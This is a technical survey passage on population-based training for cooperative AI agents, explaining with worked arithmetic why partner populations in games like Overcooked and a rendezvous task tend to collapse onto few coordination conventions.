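# Population-based training for cooperative agents, and why its populations can settle on a few strategies

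## How partner populations are made and used

In research on cooperative AI, population-based training means training an agent with many simulated partners so that it can later work with a partner it has never met. The usual illustration is a kitchen where two chefs share a reward for every soup they deliver. One chef can carry the onions while the other plates and serves, they can swap these roles, or each can cook whole soups alone. In a narrow kitchen, they also have to circulate in the same direction. Several of these arrangements work well, but only when both chefs follow the same one. If both wait with a plate, for example, nobody fills the pot. A chef that has practised with one partner knows only the arrangement they used, and the next partner may use another.

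The kitchen is a shared-reward game, also called a common-payoff or fully cooperative game, in which both players always receive the same reward. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. The policy is usually a neural network, which reinforcement learning adjusts by trial and error to raise the reward. $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the total reward that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ earn on average when they play together. In self-play, one policy controls both chefs and is trained to increase $J(\pi, \pi)$. In cross-play, the two chefs come from separate training runs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic cross-play score as the average of $J$ over pairs of policies that the same method produced from different seeds, which are the random starting points of training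 runs. A best response to a partner is a policy that earns the most with that partner.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. Driving on the left is an example. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate such a problem with a game of ten identical levers. Two players each pull a lever without consulting each other, and each earns 1 point if they chose the same one and nothing otherwise. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and scores 1 when paired with itself. Two separately trained agents have no reason to settle on the same lever, so they match about one time in ten.

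If the reward for one lever is lowered from 1 to 0.9, strangers should both pull that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. They then get 0.9 for certain, whereas guessing among the other nine would get them about 0.11 on average. Self-play never settles on that lever, because agents trained together can get 1 by agreeing on any of the others. The best policy with a copy of oneself therefore differs from the best policy with a stranger, and longer self-play does not produce the latter.

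Conventions in richer games are harder to spot. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and communicate through hints. Trained agents have used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the kitchen, gives this as an example of a code that no person would immediately understand.

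Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first episode, without further training. Hu and colleagues defined it narrowly. In their setting, several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, build agents separately, having agreed at most on a learning method. The agents then meet, so each has been built to work with strangers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses the same definition. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use the term more broadly, as another name for ad hoc teamwork, and test with partners of any kind, including people. Both definitions allow an agent to adjust within an episode. Its network's weights stay fixed, but if the network has memory, the agent can observe which way its partner walks and then go the same way.

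### Why competition is more forgiving

Self-play works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. This is because an optimal policy in these games guarantees a certain score against the strongest possible opponent, and any other opponent can only leave that score unchanged or raise it. An agent that learns such a policy without ever meeting a person will therefore get at least that score against people.

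Carroll and colleagues contrast competition with cooperation using two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and takes the branch where it expects 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent counts on its partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8. The partner chooses the wrong branch, and both get 1, the lowest payoff available.

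Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that meet head-on and have learned in self-play to swerve left or right. Either habit works when both robots share it, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Success in team games can hide this problem. Mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage came more from the agents' individual skill than from coordination with their human teammates.

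### Population-based training in the strict sense

A natural response is to let the agent practise with more than one partner. Three different procedures are called population-based training (PBT), and the oldest had nothing to do with partners. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a better way to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that govern how a network learns. For reinforcement learning, their algorithm works as follows.

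1. Start a population of networks with random weights and randomly chosen hyperparameters, and train them all at once, each on its own.
2. Measure each network's recent performance, taken as its reward over the last ten episodes.
3. When a network has trained for long enough since its last change (one to ten million steps), compare it with the others. Under one rule, truncation selection, a network in the bottom 20% throws away its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random member of the top 20%.
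4. Alter the copied hyperparameters, for instance by multiplying each at random by 1.2 or 0.8, and go on training.
5. At the end, keep the best network.

On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, a population of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance, while 40 networks with random settings and no copying reached 93%. The method uses variety only to find one good network. Jaderberg and colleagues call the method greedy and report that populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results, because too little variety remained for the search to escape a mediocre solution.

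Carroll and colleagues applied the procedure to cooperation, where a member's score depends on its partner. Their population had three members. In each round, every possible pair trained together, with one agent learning while the other stayed fixed. The worst-scoring member was then replaced by a copy of the best, and each of the copy's six hyperparameters had a 33% chance of changing by a factor of 0.75 or 1.25. These changes affect only how the copy learns afterwards, so it starts out behaving just like its parent. Three members is far fewer than the number at which Jaderberg and colleagues saw reliable results, although their tasks involved no partners and the threshold may not apply to cooperation.

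### Population play

In population play, the members learn by playing with one another, and none are copied or removed. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents this way. Before each episode, the program drew two agents at random with replacement, so an agent was sometimes paired with itself. The researchers didn't train a separate cooperator, and used the first five members of the population for the tests.

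Each member of the population is both a learner and a practice partner. If one agent tends to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise, both lose reward when they collide, and either can avoid this by switching direction. An agent's practice partners may therefore behave quite differently at the end of training than they did at the start.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses "population play" for a procedure in which the partners do not learn. Hui and colleagues cite Jaderberg's paper for "population-based training" but use the term to mean training an agent with varied partners, and they do not mention copying the best agents. Because the label could refer to any of the three procedures, readers need a study's description of its method to know what it did.

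### A frozen pool and one cooperator

The usual procedure now has two stages. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, treats it as a standard class of algorithm. The first stage builds a partner pool, a set of finished policies. The simplest way to build one is to run self-play several times from different seeds and keep the resulting policies. Fictitious Co-Play, the best-known two-stage method, starts this way. The second stage freezes the pool and trains one new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from it. Strouse and colleagues explain that freezing the partners forces the cooperator to adapt to them, because they will not adapt to it.

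In slightly simplified notation, the aim that Teiletche and colleagues set for the second stage is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{J(c_\theta, p_1) + J(c_\theta, p_2) + \cdots + J(c_\theta, p_K)}{K}, \qquad J(c_\theta, p_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $K$ is the number of partners in the pool and $p_k$ is the policy of partner $k$. The cooperator's policy is $c_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights of its network, and training changes only these weights. The shared reward at time $t$ is $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random in the game and in the two policies. The weights $\theta^*$ are those that give the highest mean return over the $K$ partners, so the cooperator should be a best response to a partner picked at random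 from the pool.

The cooperator learns about strangers only through that average. Suppose two agents earn 2 points if they meet at the same landmark and nothing otherwise, and the pool holds three partners that always go west and one that always goes east. A cooperator that always goes west averages 1.5 points, while one that watches its partner and follows averages 2, so training favours following. If a fourth westbound partner replaces the eastbound one, always going west also averages 2. Watching the partner then no longer improves the score, and if watching takes time, discounting makes going straight west score higher. The resulting agent has a perfect training score but will fail with any partner that goes east.

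Some methods change how much each partner counts in the average. Teiletche and colleagues, following an earlier method, rank partners by how well the cooperator currently does with them and draw the difficult ones more often. In their setup, with four partners, the hardest appears in 40% of episodes and the easiest in 10%. This helps a cooperator that neglects a rare kind of partner, but it cannot add a kind that the pool lacks.

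Partners do not have to be frozen. Hui and colleagues list six training modes. In some, the partners practise only with themselves or one another, while in others they also learn to work with the main agent. *ROTATE* (2025) keeps adding partners during the cooperator's training, each aimed at the cooperator's current weaknesses. The same study also trained a new cooperator on the finished pool for comparison. The original cooperator did better on three of six tasks and about equally well on the other three. The order in which partners are added can therefore matter, as well as the choice of partners, at least for pools of this kind.

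After training, researchers test the cooperator with held-out partners, which it never met in training. Strouse and colleagues used three kinds: self-play agents from unused seeds, untrained agents, and a human proxy, which is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Teiletche and colleagues instead wrote partners that follow fixed scripts, such as a chef that only fetches onions and loads the pot, or one that only waits for the soup and serves it.

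The choice of test partners affects what a good score means. Hui and colleagues warn that partners produced by the cooperator's own training method may share hidden assumptions with it. If self-play tends to produce onion-carriers, partners from unused seeds will mostly be onion-carriers too, and the test will miss the same roles as the training pool. Scripted partners can fill such gaps, but only the ones their writers thought of.

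### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues based their kitchen on the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs share a grid, and at each step a chef can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. The chefs must put three onions into a pot, one at a time, and the soup then cooks for 20 steps. They must also fetch a dish, fill it from the pot and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both chefs 20 points, and the pair tries to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. Five layouts have become standard.

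| Layout | The kitchen | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Keeping out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one chef in each; one room has the ingredients close to the pots, the other has the serving counter close by | A division of labour that suits each chef's position |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Both chefs going clockwise or both anticlockwise; otherwise they block each other |
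| Forced Coordination | Two rooms; one chef can reach the ingredients and dishes, the other the pots and the serving counter | Passing things over the counter, since neither chef can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter | Agreeing on a direction, and finding that passing onions across the counter beats carrying them round |

A pool can miss strategies more easily in some layouts than in others. In Coordination Ring, the two directions of travel are equally good, and a pool can easily contain only partners that go one way. In Forced Coordination, the walls fix each player's role, so partners cannot differ in how they divide the work, though they may still differ in smaller habits. Teiletche and colleagues use another layout, a large room where either chef can do every job, so the score depends mainly on how the chefs split the work.

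Scores from different studies are seldom comparable. Carroll and colleagues report points over 400 steps. Strouse and colleagues, whose chefs cook tomatoes, count deliveries over 540 steps. Teiletche and colleagues also reward the chefs for completing each subtask, so a pair can score points without serving anything.

### The rendezvous task

In the second test bed, the agents have almost nothing to do except settle on a convention. Two agents, each a point on a plane, must meet at a landmark. In the version that Teiletche and colleagues use, four equally good landmarks are evenly spaced on a circle, and the pair earns 2 points only if both agents converge on the same one. Both agents see the whole scene, so a cooperator can in principle wait to see where its partner is heading.

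*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes the task as a matching game extended over time. It is like the lever game, except that each player can see the other begin to move. The task is useful for research on populations because its conventions can be listed. A researcher can have each partner play with a copy of itself, note where the two meet, and count how many of the four landmarks the pool covers. The kitchen has no such list, and what makes a strategy separate there is partly a matter of judgement.

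Details vary here too. A later version of *ConventionPlay* has six landmarks, and the study also includes a variant in which some landmarks are worth more than others, which gives the pair a reason to prefer one. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) keeps four landmarks but scores every step as 1 minus the distance between the two agents minus the distance from their midpoint to the nearest landmark. Near misses therefore earn partial credit, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule an agent that goes to the wrong landmark earns the same as if it had stood still.

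## Theory: why reward alone does not keep a population varied

Each run in a self-play pool maximises only the reward that its policy earns with a copy of itself. Taken together, $K$ runs maximise

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_1)+J(\pi_2,\pi_2)+\cdots+J(\pi_K,\pi_K).$$

Each term in this sum contains only one policy, so the total does not depend on whether the members resemble one another. In the rendezvous task, four partners earn 2 points each in self-play, a total of 8, whether they all go west or each go to a different landmark. Teiletche and colleagues point out that variety can then come only from the random starting weights and the noise within each run.

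If the conventions differ in value, a narrow pool has the higher total. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, use a game with three actions and these payoffs for the pair:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent plays C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

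Three partners that all play A have a total self-play reward of 30, while three partners that play A, B and C respectively have a total of 10 + 6 + 6 = 22. A designer who wants partners that play B and C therefore needs a method other than maximising self-play reward.

A population can end up narrow in four ways. The training runs may miss a convention by chance, or they may all share a bias against it. Members that learn by playing one another may converge. A procedure that replaces some members with copies of others loses whatever the replaced members had learned. Simple models show how strong each effect can be. The arithmetic is the author's own illustration, except where a study is cited.

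### Chance: too few runs

The first model treats a training run as a lottery draw. Each run settles on convention $i$ with probability $p_i$, whatever the other runs do. One run misses that convention with probability $1-p_i$, and $n$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. With $m$ conventions, the expected number that the pool covers is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

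With four seeds and four equally likely conventions, a pool contains 2.73 distinct conventions on average. It covers all four in only 9.4% of cases, exactly three in 56%, exactly two in 33%, and just one in the remaining 1.6%. Teiletche and colleagues counted an average of 2.8 landmarks in trained pools of four, close to what equal chances would give.

The shortfall is larger when some conventions are more likely than others. The table compares a task with four equally likely conventions to a task where one convention has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each.

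| Seeds | Equal chances: expected number covered | Equal chances: probability of covering all four | Unequal chances: expected number covered | Unequal chances: probability of covering all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.73 | 9.4% | 2.02 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 3.60 | 62% | 2.71 | 15% |
| 16 | 3.96 | 96% | 3.44 | 53% |
| 32 | 4.00 | over 99.9% | 3.90 | 90% |

If all conventions are equally likely, 16 seeds are enough to cover every convention with 95% probability. It takes 39 seeds with the unequal chances, and most of the extra partners repeat the common convention.

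Here $n$ is the number of training runs, which can be far smaller than the number of partners in the pool. Fictitious Co-Play also keeps versions of each partner saved earlier in training, so that the cooperator meets less skilled partners too. Teiletche and colleagues used four runs with three saved versions each, which gave a pool of 12. If all the versions from one run follow the same convention, this pool covers at most four conventions.

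The probabilities can be unequal even when every convention earns the same reward. *ConventionPlay* includes a matching game whose four conventions contain one, one, two and six actions. Players succeed when their actions belong to the same convention, and every success earns the same reward. Two untrained players who each pick one of the ten actions at random both land in the six-action convention 36% of the time, in the two-action convention 4% of the time, and in each of the others 1% of the time. The largest convention accounts for 86% of their early successes. If each run settles on the convention that first earns it a reward, four runs with different seeds cover only about 1.5 of the four conventions on average. The study's self-play population did lean heavily towards the largest convention, with only a few policies in the ones hardest to find.

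Rahman and colleagues note that methods relying on random seeds do not guarantee enough variety. Under the lottery model, more runs could remedy this, since every convention with $p_i$ above zero eventually turns up if the designer can run training enough times.

### Shared bias: every run avoids the same convention

More runs do not help if none of them can reach a convention. In one test task from Teiletche and colleagues, two predators chase rabbits and stags. A predator can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, but catching a stag takes both predators and is worth 2. The simplified version here is a single choice, in which hunting the stag alone earns nothing.

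Let $q$ be the probability that the partner goes for the stag. Going for the stag then gives an average reward of $2q$, and going for a rabbit gives 0.5, so the stag is the better choice only if $q$ is above 0.25. The threshold is the same when the two share all rewards, because a rabbit that the partner catches adds 0.5 whichever animal the agent chooses.

Two agents that pick an animal by tossing a coin are well above this threshold. In a long chase, however, joining the hunt means reaching the same stag at the same time, which agents that move at random rarely do. Suppose an untrained partner joins 5% of the time. Going for the stag then gives an average reward of 0.1, so the agent learns to prefer rabbits. The partner learns the same preference, which lowers $q$ further and makes the stag even less rewarding. If every seed starts below 25%, the stag convention has probability zero in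 the lottery formula. Its term is then $1-(1-0)^n = 0$ for any $n$, so training more seeds does not produce any stag hunters.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove a related result for a riskier version of the game, in which each hunter has its own payoff. Both get $a$ if they hunt the stag together and $d$ if they both take hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets $c$ and the other gets $b$. The theorem covers learning by policy gradient, a standard method that shifts the probability of each action in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Each hunter starts with a random probability of choosing the stag, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = (a-b)/(d-c)$, and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair ends up hunting the stag is at most

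$$\frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}.$$

If $a=4$, $b=3$, $d=1$ and $c=-10$, a lone stag hunter loses 10, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins more than 11/12 of the time. Both hunters start below that level with probability $(11/12)^2$, or 84%, and then both move away from the stag. The overall chance that they learn to hunt it together is therefore at most 16%. This bound falls from 27% when the lone hunter loses 5 to 2% when the loss is 100. Tang and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of four losses between 5 and 100. The pairs rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew.

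A run can still succeed by chance, but this is unlikely because each run draws its own starting point and only a few are favourable. Tang and colleagues show that the number of restarts needed for a reasonable chance of success grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. With a loss of 100, it takes at least 36 runs to have a 50% chance of finding the stag.

The theorem requires $a-b$ to be smaller than $d-c$, so it does not cover the rabbit game above, where these differences are 1.5 and 0.5. If the rabbit hunters drew their starting probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, both would fall below 25% in only about 6% of runs. Every run ends in the trap only when the untrained agents all start with low probabilities. This can happen when the runs share a network design, a starting position or a reward that favours the solo task.

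A designer can often tell a chance shortfall from a shared bias by training more seeds. If chance is the cause, the number of conventions should rise roughly as the formula predicts, whereas under a shared bias it stays flat. The test is weak for very rare conventions, since one with a probability of 1% will be missing from 100 seeds about 37% of the time. The distinction still matters because more runs will fix only a chance shortfall. Correcting a shared bias requires changing the training itself, for example with the randomly altered payoffs that Tang and colleagues propose.

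### Co-training: members converge on the majority

In population play the members practise together, so a convention becomes more rewarding as more of them follow it. This does not happen across separate runs, because they cannot influence one another.

Suppose that two members earn 1 point if they follow the same convention and nothing otherwise. A fraction $x$ of the population follows A and the rest follow B. With partners drawn at random, a member that follows A earns $x$ on average and a member that follows B earns $1-x$. If each convention then grows in proportion to what its followers earn, the share that follows A in the next round is

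$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 after one round, 84/16 after two and 96/4 after three. Each round squares the ratio of A-followers to B-followers, which goes from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5 and 26. An exactly even split would persist, but a 51/49 split reaches 99/1 after seven rounds.

In the 60/40 example, the average reward per pairing rises from 0.52 to 0.93 over the first three rounds. In self-play, the total reward is the same whether members share one convention or use several equally good ones. When members practise with one another, learning removes this variety because it lowers the reward.

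Networks trained by reinforcement learning do not multiply as the followers in this model do, but reward still pushes each of them towards the more common strategy, because a member that meets A-followers 60% of the time earns more by moving towards A. This push is weaker if members can see what a partner is doing and adjust, since a mixed pair then loses little reward.

The same pressure can arise when the partners learn alongside the cooperator. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train both at once to maximise

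$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(c,\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\right]+J(c,c)+\alpha D(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n).$$

Here $c$ is the cooperator, $D$ measures how differently the partners behave, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this diversity bonus. Without the bonus, two partners that pull the same lever in the lever game give a total of 5, because all five pairings succeed. If the partners pull different levers, the cooperator can match only one of them, and the total drops to 4. A varied population therefore scores higher only if the bonus adds more than the 1 point lost.

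Lupu and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column. The first column pays 1 with either of two rows. Eight other columns each pay 1 with a single row, and a few near misses pay 0.02. They trained 50 populations of two partners without the bonus, each with its own cooperator, and 50 agents by plain self-play. Both kinds of agent earned the maximum payoff in self-play. When paired with others of their own kind from separate runs, both did only slightly better than chance, with no significant difference between them. Training with a population of two therefore gave the cooperator no clear advantage over self-play.

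In the version with the bonus, cooperators settled on the first column and did as well with strangers as with themselves. This is partly because the table lets two partners choose different rows for the first column and both succeed with the same cooperator, so variety does not reduce reward there. A game without such a column would be a harder test of the bonus.

### Copying: variety drifts away

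Population-based training in the strict sense adds another loss, because it overwrites some members with copies of others. Suppose that all $N$ members score equally well, and that each round fills the population with copies of members drawn at random with replacement. As a measure of variety, take $V$, the probability that two random draws from the population follow different conventions. Two draws come from the same parent with probability $1/N$, and in that case they cannot differ. On average, therefore,

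$$V_{\text{next}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)V.$$

Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it happens even when no convention is better than another. A population of 40 loses half its variety in about 27 rounds, and a population of ten in about seven. A population of three loses a third of its variety in each round.

Real procedures replace only some members at a time. In the three-member population of Carroll and colleagues, replacing the worst member with a copy of the best would also remove a third of the variety per round on average if the ranking were random. Even if all three members had started with different conventions, at most two conventions could remain just after the first replacement.

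Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of their networks in experiments on image generation and Atari games, neither of which involved a partner. In both, every final network descended from one initial network. They explain that each replacement copies a single other member of the population, so the number of original lines can fall but never rise. Several large families survived for a long time before one took over. The networks' scores differed, so selection as well as chance contributed to this outcome.

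Agents copied from the same ancestor may still behave differently, since each copy goes on learning and could in principle change its convention. In a cooperative task, however, a copy that has inherited a working convention has little reason to change it, because it would lose reward by doing so.

Copying and co-training also reinforce each other. In a population of ten members that earn points by matching their partners, six might follow A and four B. The B-followers score lowest because they meet fewer partners like themselves. If each round replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, the split becomes 8/2 and then 10/0. Drift alone would take much longer to remove the minority.

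### What the cooperator inherits

Suppose that a frozen pool contains nine partners that play A and one that plays B, and that the pair earns 1 point for matching. If the game lasts a single move, the cooperator has to choose before it has seen anything. Playing A with probability $s$ earns

$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s$$

on average, which is highest when $s=1$. The best response to this pool is always to play A. It scores 0.9 in training and 0 with every B-partner. Tang and colleagues make the same point about their own method for training adaptive agents: it does not apply to one-move games, because the agent knows nothing about the other player beforehand.

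In a longer game the cooperator can gain by watching its partner, as in the earlier example with two landmarks. Suppose the two agents play 20 moves and see each other's choices. A cooperator that starts with A and then copies its partner scores 20 with an A-partner and 19 with a B-partner, for an average of 19.9. A cooperator that always plays A averages 18.

The incentive to adapt depends on how much reward a cooperator loses while finding out about its partner. *ConventionPlay* notes that this loss can make an adaptive policy score lower than a specialist trained for one partner. If the cooperator must give up one move with every partner, adapting averages 19, which is still better than the 18 from always playing A. But with 99 A-partners and one B-partner, always playing A averages 19.8, which is better than adapting. A cooperator can therefore learn to ignore a convention that is present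 in its pool.

*ConventionPlay* also measured how much it helps to draw rare conventions more often. In the game with conventions of one, one, two and six actions, it compared two ways of sampling the same self-play population. One drew policies at random, so the largest convention dominated. The other grouped policies that scored similarly with the same partners, drew a group at random, and then drew a policy from it. In a test with one fixed partner per convention, all weighted equally, the best versions of the second method raised the return by about 40%.

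Rebalancing the pool helps only a cooperator that can observe its partner. In the one-move game, changing the pool from a nine-to-one split to five-to-five makes A and B equally good choices, but the cooperator still fails with half of its partners.

### What a sufficient pool must contain

Rahman and colleagues ask what a pool would need to contain if the designer knew nothing about future partners, and they start from the responses the cooperator might need. A coverage set is a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible partner. The set of all policies is trivially a coverage set. A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

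In the three-action game at the start of this section, the best response to a partner that plays A is A, and the same holds for B and C. One of these three actions is also a best response to any partner that mixes its actions, so the minimum coverage set has three members. In a grid world where two agents must reach the same corner together, the set has four members. In a foraging task where the agents collect three objects jointly, it has six, one for each order of collection.

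A sufficient pool then contains, for every policy in the minimum coverage set, at least one partner to which that policy is a best response. This is a stricter test of variety than counting partners that look different. Two chefs who carry onions by different routes add only one useful case if the cooperator should plate and serve for both. But two partners that behave alike most of the time both belong in the pool if the right response to one is wrong for the other.

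In the three-action game, training with a complete pool of partners raises a cooperator's average payoff only if the cooperator can identify its partner. A cooperator trained only with A-partners plays A and earns 10, 0 and 4 with the three kinds of partner, an average of 4.67. A cooperator trained with the complete pool does no better if it must choose without knowing its partner, since always playing A and always playing C both average 4.67. If it can identify its partner, it earns 10, 6 and 6, an average of 7.33.

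Rahman and colleagues assume a cooperator that can infer its partner's policy and carry out the matching response. In their experiments, the cooperator learned about its partner from the rewards at the end of each episode and kept that information over several episodes, which gave it more opportunity to adapt than zero-shot coordination allows.

Checking every possible partner to find the set is impossible when there are infinitely many policies, so the researchers choose a number $K$ and search for that many members. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, found four or five of the six members in the foraging task.

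It is also debatable whether a pool needs to cover every possible partner. In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, the minimum coverage set includes all ten levers, because a partner might pull any of them. Under the stricter definition of zero-shot coordination, a sensible partner pulls the lever that stands out, so practising with partners who pull the other nine is unnecessary. A designer who knows which partners are likely can use a smaller pool. Human partners may have habits that no symmetry argument would predict, so the wider set is the safer target for them, though it may also include partners unlike any person.

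### What the models leave out

The lottery model depends on the probabilities $p_i$, which nobody knows before training. Training many seeds would give an estimate of them in the rendezvous task, but the conventions in the kitchen cannot be listed, so even the number of terms in the sum is unknown there.

The models also assign each policy exactly one convention, but a neural network can follow different conventions from different starting positions and can change its behavior during training. Policies may not fall into separate compatible groups either. *ConventionPlay* warns that some tasks have non-transitive structures, in which one policy works with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third fail together. The number of conventions then depends on how the researcher groups the policies.

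Longer tasks allow more combinations of choices. If a kitchen involved ten independent two-way choices, such as which direction to walk and who fetches the plates, it would have 1,024 complete conventions, and a pool of 32 partners could contain at most about 3% of them. A few well-chosen partners could still be enough if the cooperator learns to handle each choice separately, because it might then cope with combinations it has never met. Whether a network does this or memorises whole partners depends on the network and its training, and none of these models includes either.

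## Audits: which strategies trained populations contain

To find out which conventions a training method produces, researchers train a population and inspect it. In the rendezvous task, they can watch where each pair meets. In the kitchen, they have to infer strategies from joint scores, counts of completed jobs, the actions that policies choose in the same situation, or the response that each policy calls for. A population can look varied by one of these measures and narrow by another.

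### Joint scores

A cross-play matrix lists the score of every pair of policies in a population. The table gives invented scores for four policies in Coordination Ring, a narrow loop where both chefs have to walk in the same direction.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy 2 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Policy 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
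| Policy 4 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are all high. Policies 1 and 2 also do well together, as do policies 3 and 4, while every other pairing scores 20 or less. The high scores form two square blocks, which suggests two conventions, probably the two directions of travel. The average score is 37 in cross-play, against 90 in self-play. This gap shows that some policies clash, but not that they form two groups, because the average would be the same if every pair of different policies scored 37.

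The blocks are easy to see here only because compatible policies are listed next to each other in the table. In a larger matrix, researchers use a clustering algorithm to find them. *ConventionPlay* uses one that compares the policies' rows. The researcher has to choose the number of groups, either from statistics of the matrix or from knowledge of the task.

Differences in skill can distort the comparison, so *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides each pair's score by the average of the two self-play scores. When it makes no difference which chef a policy controls, the similarity of policies $i$ and $j$ is

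$$s(i,j)=\frac{2J(\pi_i,\pi_j)}{J(\pi_i,\pi_i)+J(\pi_j,\pi_j)},$$

with any value above 1 cut to 1. In the example, policies 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, and policies 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.11.

A low cross-play score can also mean that one of the policies is incompetent. Suppose policy 4 had learned almost nothing and scored 5 with every partner, including itself. Its similarity to policy 1 would be about 0.1, and a clustering algorithm might put it in its own group, as if it followed a third convention. Its self-play score of 5 would show that it is simply incompetent. Two such policies would have a similarity of 1, because they score as badly together as each does with itself. If all the scores are zero, the formula is undefined, and the study sets the similarity to 1 because both policies have failed. A block in the matrix can therefore consist of policies that failed but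 share no convention.

A poor self-play score does not prove incompetence either. A chef that only loads pots and a chef that only serves soup each score 0 with a copy of themselves, but they may score 100 together. *ConventionPlay* tried a second way of finding conventions, which cannot represent such a pair. It gives each policy a membership weight between 0 and 1 for every convention. To predict a pair's score, it multiplies the two policies' weights for each convention by that convention's value, then adds up the products. Any weights that predict 100 for the loader and server together also predict at least 100 for one of them in self-play, although each actually scores 0. *ConventionPlay* acknowledges that the method does not suit tasks where the players need different roles and nothing in the environment indicates who should take which.

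### Counts of meeting places and jobs

The matrix shows which policies work well together, but a researcher has to watch them play to learn what they do. Teiletche and colleagues did this with self-play populations in both test beds. For the rendezvous task, they trained five sets of four policies, each from its own seed. Every policy then played 20 episodes with a copy of itself, and the table shows where each one met its copy most often.

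| Set | Most frequent landmark of each policy | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, South, West, East | 4 |
| 2 | South, East, North, South | 3 |
| 3 | West, South, North, South | 3 |
| 4 | East, South, West, East | 3 |
| 5 | West, West, West, West | 1 |

These sets cover 2.8 landmarks on average, against the 2.73 expected if every policy picks one of the four at random. Chance could also explain the apparent collapse in set 5, since with random choices, all four policies in at least one of the five sets would pick the same landmark about 8% of the time. Across all 20 policies, West came first seven times, South six, East four and North three. Random choices would be at least this uneven more than half the time. Random choice is therefore enough to explain why the sets miss landmarks, although 20 policies are too few to rule out a mild bias. If the true probabilities matched these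 shares, a set of four would cover 2.65 landmarks on average, which is too close to 2.73 for five sets to distinguish.

Counting only each policy's most frequent landmark also makes the pools look slightly less varied than they are. Seven of the 20 policies used a second landmark in at least 15% of their episodes, and including these second landmarks raises the average to 3.2. A cooperator training with one of these policies would sometimes have to follow it to its second landmark.

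The kitchen audit gave a different result. Teiletche and colleagues again trained five sets of four self-play policies and recorded each job's share of all completed jobs. In their version, a chef must start the pot as a separate step. A pair that delivers every soup and uses three onions per soup needs ten jobs for each: fetching an onion three times, putting an onion in the pot three times, and doing each of the other four jobs once. The second column below is calculated from these counts, and the other two come from the audit.

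| Job | Share if every three-onion soup is delivered | Average share across 20 policies | Policies with a share above 0% after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | 30% | 44% | 20 |
| Put it in the pot | 30% | 36% | 20 |
| Start the pot | 10% | 6% | 12 |
| Fetch a dish | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| Scoop the soup | 10% | 3% | 9 |
| Serve it | 10% | 0% | 0 |

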